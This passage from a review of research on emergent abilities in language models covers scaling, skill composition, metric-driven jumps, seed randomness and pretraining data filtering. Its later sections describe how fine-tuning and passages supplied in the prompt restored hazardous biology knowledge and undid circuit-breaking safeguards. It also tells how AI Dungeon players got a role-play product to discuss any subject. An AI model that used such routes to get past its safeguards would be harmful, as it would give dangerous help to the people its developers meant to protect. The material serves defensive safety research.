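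Later work has kept the idea of separate units but revised the account of the order in which networks learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model predicts well how the loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the order depends both on a unit's frequency and on how hard the unit is to learn given what the network has already learned. For a network that must compute the eighth power of a number, for example, it is probably easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times, even if squaring never appears as a separate task.

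In one experiment, Minniti and colleagues built harder puzzles on top of easier ones. When the harder puzzles appeared slightly more often than the easier ones, the network learned the easier ones first. When the harder ones appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, by a more direct route. Only the mixture of data had changed. A forecast based on frequency alone would have predicted the wrong order in the first case. However, the researchers worked with artificial puzzles and with writing numbers out in English words, and they say that they have yet to test the framework on ordinary language or large models.

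Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on ordinary pre-training in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in training. The 91 test tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. Each answer was marked only as right or wrong, which can make gradual progress look sudden. The models learned the tasks at different times but in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. Tasks that combined two skills mostly came after the individual skills.

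Liu and colleagues could also predict much of a combined task's progress from the model's internal activity on related tasks, without testing the combined task during training. This is the most encouraging result for forecasters among these theories. But the similar order appeared only when they counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, and it disappeared when they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead. They also chose all 91 tasks in advance, and these were much simpler than the tasks that would concern a safety assessor.

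### Skills in combination

Arora and Goyal assume that each passage of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a large shared set, and that well-chosen multiple-choice questions would reveal where a model fails to understand the passage. They also assume that errors on those questions rise and fall with the excess loss. They take the scaling law as given and don't try to explain how training achieves it.

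They use this to derive a rule about combinations of skills. If passages are joined at random in pairs, each double passage requires random pairs of skills, and a model that made mistakes on 5% of the single passages will make them on roughly 10% of the double ones. A larger model with half the excess loss will make mistakes on only about 5% of the double passages, so it is as good at pairs of skills as the smaller model was at single skills. Since a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess loss, each tenfold increase should double the number of skills a model can combine, from one to two, then to four and eight.

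A set of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Testing each triple for one minute, day and night, would take 316 years. Most triples would be harmless or pointless, and a tester can sample them, but a sample can easily miss the few that matter. Arora and Goyal give the example of 10,000 skills and a model trained on ten trillion tokens. Their theory predicts that the model would be proficient in most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text can't have contained more than a tiny fraction of them.

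The result depends most on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, which real text doesn't do. Contract law and cookery, for example, seldom appear in the same paragraph. The result is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular combination of skills, and Arora and Goyal accept that models may fail to learn many skills and combinations. Finally, the result concerns answering questions about passages like those in training, which is quite different from carrying out a long task.

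Tests so far have given mixed results. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) picked random sets of language skills and asked chatbots to write a short text showing all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and they calculated that it had probably not seen many of those combinations before. Composition is therefore the only theory here with some support from a leading commercial model of the time, but the support is indirect because the test didn't check the predicted doubling.

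Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a weaker result in an experiment with less doubt about what the training data contained. They invented a world of fictional people and places and divided its facts among simulated experts. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the experts' writing and asked it questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, such as "In which country is this person's employer based?" The model knew nearly all of the single facts but correctly answered only 34% of the combined questions, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it correctly answered over 60%. They also cite earlier work in which models' failure to combine facts they knew did not shrink with scale, which is hard to reconcile with Arora and Goyal's rule. So combination may depend heavily on whether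 a model can work in steps, and a test that allows only an immediate answer could badly understate the model's abilities.

### Components that useful and harmful skills share

If skills are built from common parts, developers can't easily train a model for useful work without also training much of what harmful work requires. Arora and Goyal assume something close to this in their theory, where different kinds of text, such as news, science and code, draw on the same skills. However, none of the experiments described so far tested hazardous skills, so the argument rests on examining what useful and harmful tasks involve.

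Debugging and exploitation overlap the most. A programmer who repairs a crash has to read unfamiliar code, follow a value through it, notice that the code copies text without checking the length, and construct an input that triggers the crash reliably. An attacker has to do all of that and then turn the crash into control of the machine. This last step takes further skill, but a model trained to be an excellent debugger already has much of the skill an attacker needs. People dispute whether the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, arose in this way.

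A good tutor works out what a student wrongly believes, chooses the explanation most likely to change the student's mind, and adjusts when the student hesitates. A manipulator makes the same estimates about a victim. Much of the difference is in their aims and willingness to deceive, which are closer to propensities than to capabilities. A developer can train a model not to manipulate people, but could hardly remove its ability to judge what will convince them without making it a worse teacher.

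The overlap is probably smaller for laboratory help. Diagnosing a failed experiment or adapting a published method to different equipment is ordinary scientific support that would also help someone doing weapons work. But that person would still need dangerous materials, hands-on skill and information that rarely appears in public text.

Filtering attack tutorials out of the training data is a weaker safeguard when skills share components, because it removes examples of those components combined into an attack but leaves the components themselves. Estimates of the risk based on how rarely such tutorials appear will also be too low, because the components are common throughout the data.

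### Whether imitation has a ceiling

A reasonable objection is that a system trained to imitate people should be no better than they are. If so, its unrequested skills would at least stop at human level.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in records of online games, without giving them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

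They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move and 20% make each of three different blunders. A model that copies these proportions plays the good move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. This works like a vote among the players, which the good move wins because the mistakes are split. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting a model that only reproduces the proportions can't beat the best of its sources.

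The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves varied less, so a vote had less to correct. They also warn that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Abreu and colleagues describe two more ways past the ceiling. A model can combine different people's knowledge, which their two-step questions tested. Through selection, it can also learn each subject from the people who know it, if experts write mostly about their own subjects. In their invented world, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own areas. No individual knows cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, and a model could exceed everyone in breadth without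 exceeding the best person in any one field. Their account doesn't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. If a textbook prints the product of two large primes before the primes themselves, its author only had to multiply, but a network has to factorise the product to predict the primes. Scientific papers likewise report measurements that the scientists couldn't have predicted. Training on such text therefore rewards some skills that its writers lacked, although a network may not be able to learn them.

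The ceiling matters less once developers add reinforcement learning, because it doesn't require anyone to have demonstrated the answer. Zhang and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement and far surpassed the leading conventional chess program of its day. When a scorer can check results automatically, for example by testing whether a program works or a proof is correct, the skill of the people who wrote the pre-training text doesn't obviously limit the model's skill.

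### Memorisation and in-context learning

Some critics doubt that there are new skills to explain. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string together plausible text without understanding it. Arora and Goyal discuss a stronger claim with the same name, that everything a model does was already in its training text.

The stronger claim is hard to maintain in general. The number of possible skill combinations is evidence against it, as are the combined questions that Abreu and colleagues had kept out of the training data. It can still be true of a particular score, because test questions do leak into training text and a model that has seen the answers will look more able than it is. The original criticism, about understanding, may be right, but it offers little reassurance, since an attack program runs whether or not its author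 understood it. Memorised material can also be dangerous. For some kinds of weapons knowledge, accurate recall may be most of what a user wants.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues raised a different doubt, suggesting that supposedly emergent abilities may really be in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that gives this idea some support. When they continued training a model on text in a new language, its in-context learning almost entirely collapsed within the first 2,000 steps. The model still learned the language, but it did not develop the abilities that should have followed.

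Nobody programmed in-context learning, so attributing many unexpected abilities to it reduces them to one unexpected ability with many uses. This explanation also changes what a high score means for safety. If a model can do something dangerous only after reading several worked examples, the user must already have those examples, and the model adds less to what that person could do alone. Evaluators can check whether a model needs the examples by running the same test with and without them.

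## Comparisons across model sizes: do abilities appear suddenly?

If a network learns skills one at a time while its average loss falls smoothly, a test of one skill could show no ability in small models and then a sharp rise in larger ones. Researchers have plotted many such curves, and a good number have this shape. They disagree about whether the rise comes from the models or from how people score the tests.

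### Predictable loss, surprising scores

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers could calculate how far a bigger training run would lower the loss, but not which tasks the resulting model would be able to do. Being able to predict the loss made an expensive run a safer investment. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

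Besides GPT-3's addition, there are two other examples of sharp improvement with size. The first is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The second is a family of Google models that write programs. The share of their attempts that solved a given problem barely changed as the models grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion.

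Wei and colleagues collected dozens of these cases and listed the size at which each ability appeared. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, GPT-3 stayed near zero up to 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA up to 68 billion. On TruthfulQA, which measures how truthfully a model answers, the largest Gopher model was the only one in its family to beat chance, by more than 20 points. No GPT-3 model beat chance, but the test's makers had deliberately picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

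Some prompting methods can also work only above a certain model size. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps did not help until models reached around 100 billion parameters. An evaluator who drops a technique because it does nothing for a small model may therefore underestimate what a larger model can do.

These thresholds are specific to particular model families. DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, though both used about the same amount of computation in training. The plots also have wide gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 came in sizes of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with no size in between, so we can't tell from its addition scores of 8% and 80% whether the ability jumped suddenly or climbed steadily across that thirteenfold difference.

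### How marking can produce a jump

The main objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the paper behind the House science committee's claim that statistical analysis had "debunked" emergence. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

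probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

The table shows what this does to steady progress.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens out of 5 | Probability that a 5-token answer is entirely right | Probability that a 20-token answer is entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

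Each successive model makes one fewer mistake per five tokens. When five-token answers are marked as right or wrong, the three models score 3%, 17% and 59%. With 20-token answers, the ability seems to be missing from the first two models and present in the third.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. If p is 0.3, the model gets a five-token answer entirely right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero nearly four times in five, so a researcher could easily conclude that it has no ability. A test of 10,000 questions would yield about 24 correct answers.

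Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required exact answers, scores jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, and the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

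"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed published BIG-Bench results because most of the models with claimed emergent abilities weren't open to outside queries. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under two of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that compress and rebuild images. These networks improved smoothly with size when scored by average error, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images rebuilt with less than a chosen error.

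The formula is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's errors are not independent. If errors tend to occur together, the model gets more answers entirely right than p^L predicts, and the distortion is smaller. In their arithmetic tests, though, exact scores fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on the correct answer for six BIG-Bench tasks and found it already falling across small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they couldn't use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

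Schaeffer and colleagues claim less in the paper than its reputation suggests. The paper says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the argument as conditional: if people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, and another metric makes it predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

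All-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter for assessing harm. An attack program with one wrong memory address usually crashes its target without giving the attacker control, and an intrusion that needs twenty steps fails if the twelfth step does. If a model goes from almost never completing such a task to completing it half the time, the risk to the target rises suddenly, even if the model improved gradually at the individual steps. However, a skilled user may be able to repair a nearly correct answer. In that case, exact scores understate the danger, and partial-credit scores are a better warning.

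Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth measures for tasks on which others had already seen a jump, and tested them on existing models. Their results are good evidence about what caused those jumps, but weaker evidence that someone with only the small models could have predicted them. Recording a forecast before training the larger model would be a stronger test.

Even a good forecast of the smooth quantity can still lead to a large error in predicting success on the whole task. Suppose a researcher predicts that a future model will get each step of a long task right with probability 0.95, and the true figure is 0.97. For a task of 100 steps, the formula gives success rates of 0.6% and 4.8%, so an error of two percentage points per step becomes an eightfold error in the result. Measuring partial progress and using large tests, the practical advice that follows from the objection, is still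 sound, but it only reduces the surprise.

### Jumps that remain when researchers plot loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that model size was the wrong variable to plot abilities against. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, after training on more and better text with less computation. They proposed using pre-training loss instead, since it reflects both model size and the amount of training text.

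"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of more than 30 models on 12 sets of tasks. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small with a lot of training and another was large with less. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. After that the scores climbed gradually, so only the start of the improvement was sudden.

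Marking alone can't easily explain this. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice exam questions in much the same format as MMLU and is also marked right or wrong, yet its scores rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the results differ because MMLU's questions are harder.

They also tried smooth measures on the two sets of exam questions, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but this was little evidence that the models were learning which answers were right. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that puts 60% on one wrong option and splits the rest evenly scores about 1.15. It can improve from 1.15 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of wrong answers. None of the models with a loss above 2.2 beat 0.75.

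This is the best evidence that some jumps don't come only from how answers are marked, but Du and colleagues applied smooth measures only to the exam questions and kept exact marking for the word problems. Another measure might still show gradual progress in the flat region, as the loss on correct answers did for Wei and colleagues.

A loss threshold also explains why an ability appears at different sizes in different model families. Suppose the Chinchilla scaling law holds and an ability appears once the excess loss, the part that a better model can remove, drops below 0.49 nats. A model trained on 100 billion tokens would then need about 13 billion parameters, while one trained on a trillion tokens would need only about 1.5 billion. A regulation based on parameter count would treat these two models very differently, though they have the same ability.

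Other developers can't assume that the threshold of 2.2 applies to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn against comparing loss values between models trained on different text. They also say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales. They found this threshold by training models past it, and their method gives no way to find another before a model has crossed it.

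### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

Multiple-choice answers can be a single letter, so answer length can't explain why those scores are unpredictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), all three researchers behind the mirage paper worked with other colleagues to test five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and trace the steps that produce each score.

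The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The evaluator discards everything except the answer options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It then marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

The result becomes harder to predict at the rescaling step, because it then depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6. A forecaster who knew in advance that the correct answer would get 0.4 still wouldn't know the score.

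To see how much this matters, the researchers calculated how closely the result on each question tracked the amount of computation used in training. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the original probability of the correct answer. After rescaling, only 40% did, and the final right-or-wrong marking lowered the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

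Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another may change the result on one question but not on another. The Brier score has the same problem, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice, because a smooth measure can remove a jump from a plot of existing models and still be hard to extrapolate to the next model.

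Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. This might be possible, because they found that the probabilities of right and wrong options often rise together as scale increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether such forecasts could be accurate.

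### How often scores follow a trend

Famous examples of jumps are weak evidence of how common jumps are, since people remember the striking ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) classified the results on all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, the pattern forecasters hope for.

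Only some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps, where scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. Lourie, Hu and Cho call this "breakthrough" scaling. On others, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, the results were too noisy to show a pattern, or there was no trend. The study therefore does not show that 61% of abilities emerge suddenly. The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it is not an estimate for language models in general, but it does show that irregular results are easy to find on well-known tests.

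The trends also varied with how each study was set up. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and another by Magnusson and colleagues. On one of them, a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in the first study and followed a clean trend in the second, though the two studies offered different numbers of answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a trend visible in the first study disappeared in the second, whose models covered a narrower range of loss. The text researchers use to measure loss can matter too. For a test of conversational questions, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

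Some of this irregularity may come from poorly chosen training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with different combinations of settings. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't see any scaling law in the loss. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so researchers who don't tune them carefully may mistake the effects of bad settings for unpredictability. But this experiment concerned loss, and nobody knows how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become predictable with better tuning.

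### Same data, same loss, similar abilities

Models trained on the same data to a similar loss seem to perform about equally well on downstream tasks, even if the rest of their training differed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) reported this in *LLMs on the Line*, where they found that the choice of data mattered most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and describe it as holding across changes in a model's size, design, training settings and division of text into tokens. Du and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since they kept the data fixed.

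If a developer has thoroughly tested one model and then reaches the same loss on the same data with a more efficient design, the new model should have broadly similar abilities, which helps anyone assessing it. Redesigning the network will probably not add surprising skills unless it lowers the loss.

Developers can't use the correspondence between loss and performance to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will do. Two such models with equal loss would probably surprise their developers in the same way. The correspondence also depends on the models having the same training data, and in practice developers change the data from one generation to the next. Finally, it describes models before post-training, which is where much of the recent progress has come from. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with equal pre-training loss performed differently after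 further training on specific tasks.

### What the plots leave out

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the sudden appearance of abilities as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that smooth measures remove some jumps but not others, including some differences between training runs that vary only in their random seed. The evidence suggests that the way answers were scored explains many of the early examples, that a few hard tasks do seem to have a real starting point, and that neither finding makes most task scores easy to predict.

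Krakauer and colleagues would say that neither side can identify emergence from a plot of scores against size, because the plot can't show whether a simpler description of the system has become available. A model might add better because it has learned a compact method or because it has learned more rules of thumb, and either could produce a smooth curve or a jump. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened, as Baeumel and colleagues did with three-digit sums.

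A curve of scores may also measure something other than the ability people care about. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A score can shift when someone changes only the names in an arithmetic problem. Psychologists deal with similar problems by combining many tests to estimate an underlying ability, but when researchers did this for language models, the "ability" they extracted was largely a stand-in for the model's size.

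All of these studies also start from a list of tests. Wei and colleagues suggested looking for future emergent abilities among the dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance. That is sensible, but it can only find abilities that someone has already written a test for. Ganguli and colleagues tried language models on recommending products, a task people rarely used them for, and were surprised to find that larger models became increasingly able to do it with very little help. No one had plotted how this ability grew with scale.

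The makers of the video game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any subject, so a product that seemed to have a single purpose gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The makers could not have predicted GPT-3's other abilities from a plot of fantasy-writing scores against model size, however smooth the curve.

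## Controlled training experiments: chance, timing and missing data

Each point on a plot of scores against model size usually comes from a single training run. If a larger model can do something a smaller one can't, the cause may be size or chance. To find out which, researchers have to train the same model many times, changing one thing at a time. This is too expensive with the largest models, so most of these experiments use small ones.

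### The luck of the random seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied network size and the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. For one task, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, so a network could succeed only if it had learned a method that works on longer numbers than it had seen. At each size, they trained networks from 200 different seeds and kept everything else the same.

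At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that did badly. As size increased, the scores for a single seed could rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on the seed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of networks that got at least 20% of the sums right rose more gradually, except at the point where success first became possible.

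A made-up example shows how much this can mislead. Suppose that 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% of random seeds produce a model that learns a skill at four successive sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The developer first sees the skill at the third size if the first two models fail to learn it and the third succeeds, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38. The table gives the other results, along with those for a developer who trains ten models at each size.

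| Model size | Share of seeds that learn the skill | Probability that the first success comes at this size, with one run per size | The same probability with ten runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Second | 20% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Third | 50% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Largest | 80% | 0.30 | below 0.001 |

With one run per size, there is also an 8% chance that no model learns the skill. Developers could follow the same recipe and report different thresholds without making a mistake, because the apparent threshold is partly luck. It also depends on the number of runs, since with ten runs per size it will almost always be at one of the two smallest sizes. A developer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a skill that only 5% of seeds learn.

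Luck can also make a larger model look worse. In the example, there is a 10% chance that the third model learns the skill and the largest doesn't. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer of the larger networks succeeded, although those that did were still improving with size. Some of the irregular trends that Lourie, Hu and Cho found on standard tests could have the same cause.

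The split into two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. The split therefore doesn't come from all-or-nothing scoring, which explains many other jumps.

The networks did need to reach a minimum size. In the addition task, successful networks appeared abruptly once the design had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that collect information from earlier tokens) in each layer. Most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so anyone who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated it.

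Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train full language models hundreds of times, so they approximated this by partly retraining two openly available Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each model's last attention layer and output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around 25% or higher.

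A score near zero means that a model hardly ever gave a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so this split mostly reflects whether a model learned the exam's format. It is weaker evidence that models acquire knowledge by chance. Still, the losses on the exam questions also formed clusters, while the same models' ordinary training losses were spread smoothly around a single peak. A developer watching the training loss couldn't have told which runs had learned the format.

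In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fit that example. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is the correct rule in English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can swim does bark", which the second rule turns into "Can the dog that swim does bark?". The question examples in the training data fit both rules, though other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

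When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, networks with three layers scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. With more layers, each network was more systematic, but the networks differed more from one another. A programmer would have written one of the two rules into the code. In these experiments, the examples left both rules possible, and which one a network learned depended partly on the seed.

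### What changes when an ability appears

Zhao and colleagues show that some networks succeed where others fail, but they do not show what the successful networks have learned. To find out, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and copies saved throughout training.

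For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, and these weights form its attention pattern. A pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence followed by most of the same sequence again, and the model had to supply the next item. For example, if the prompt is "4 7 2 9 4 7 2", the answer is 9. A model can solve this with two kinds of head. The first gives its weight to the token just before each position, so the position of the 9 records that a 2 came before it. The second uses that record to find the 9 from the final 2 and copies it.

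All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, but at the smaller sizes some seeds never did. The models that succeeded learned it at very different points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average. Each successful model's probability of giving the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, attention heads that had spread their weight almost evenly over the prompt began to show the two useful patterns.

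To test whether that was a coincidence, the researchers took the last copy that failed and ran it with attention patterns from the first copy that succeeded, leaving the rest of it unchanged. With patterns from 16 heads, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. Patterns from single heads recovered much less. The rest of the network could therefore nearly do the task, but the earlier copy was not yet attending to the right parts of the input. The same happened in the other tasks, which included identifying who received something in a sentence about two people.

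Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task to see why such patterns are hard to learn. A network read 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. Finding two of the right three doesn't improve the network's predictions, because the third can always reverse the answer, so training has little partial progress to build on. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped, and the order of the drops varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the networks learned almost at once.

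Longer inputs made the search much harder. In a second artificial task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Networks learned this for short rows, but with 512 cells none had made any progress after 10,000 training steps, even though the rule was no more complicated. With the same kind of nudge, they learned it immediately. So a network whose score is flat may be close to gaining an ability and lack only a single component.

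Networks with more attention heads did better on both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so adding heads raises the chance that one finds it, which might also explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often. In one of the two tasks, a network that mixed information between positions in a different way learned about ten times faster than a standard one. If developers find a design that speeds up learning like this for language in general, abilities could appear in smaller models than past models would suggest.

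This is good causal evidence, but it could be gathered only after the ability had appeared, because the researchers needed a copy that had it to repair the one that didn't. They mostly used single prompts to test elementary skills, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their results don't show whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

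Researchers measure the effect of filtering training data by training matching models from scratch, with and without certain documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm, and tested for it using multiple-choice questions on safer material as a proxy.

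The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the suspect documents from the final stage to a small classifier and put the harmless ones back. Running the filters used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The test had to be fixed first, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, while random guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second test in which the model scored each answer separately. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their results on general tests hardly changed.

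The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text, in this case about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then received safeguards against using it. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid one of those later safeguards, called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

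O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training text, which may be right, but they didn't test it.

Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. On a set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use such passages, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

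Testing a filtered model on its own can therefore understate what it can do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search tool could read the passage without the model. The risk then depends on how much the model adds by explaining or applying the material, which their multiple-choice questions can't measure.

Anthropic researchers published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They removed pretraining documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing gets 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank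 from 8.7 points to 5.8. The fall is real, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot.

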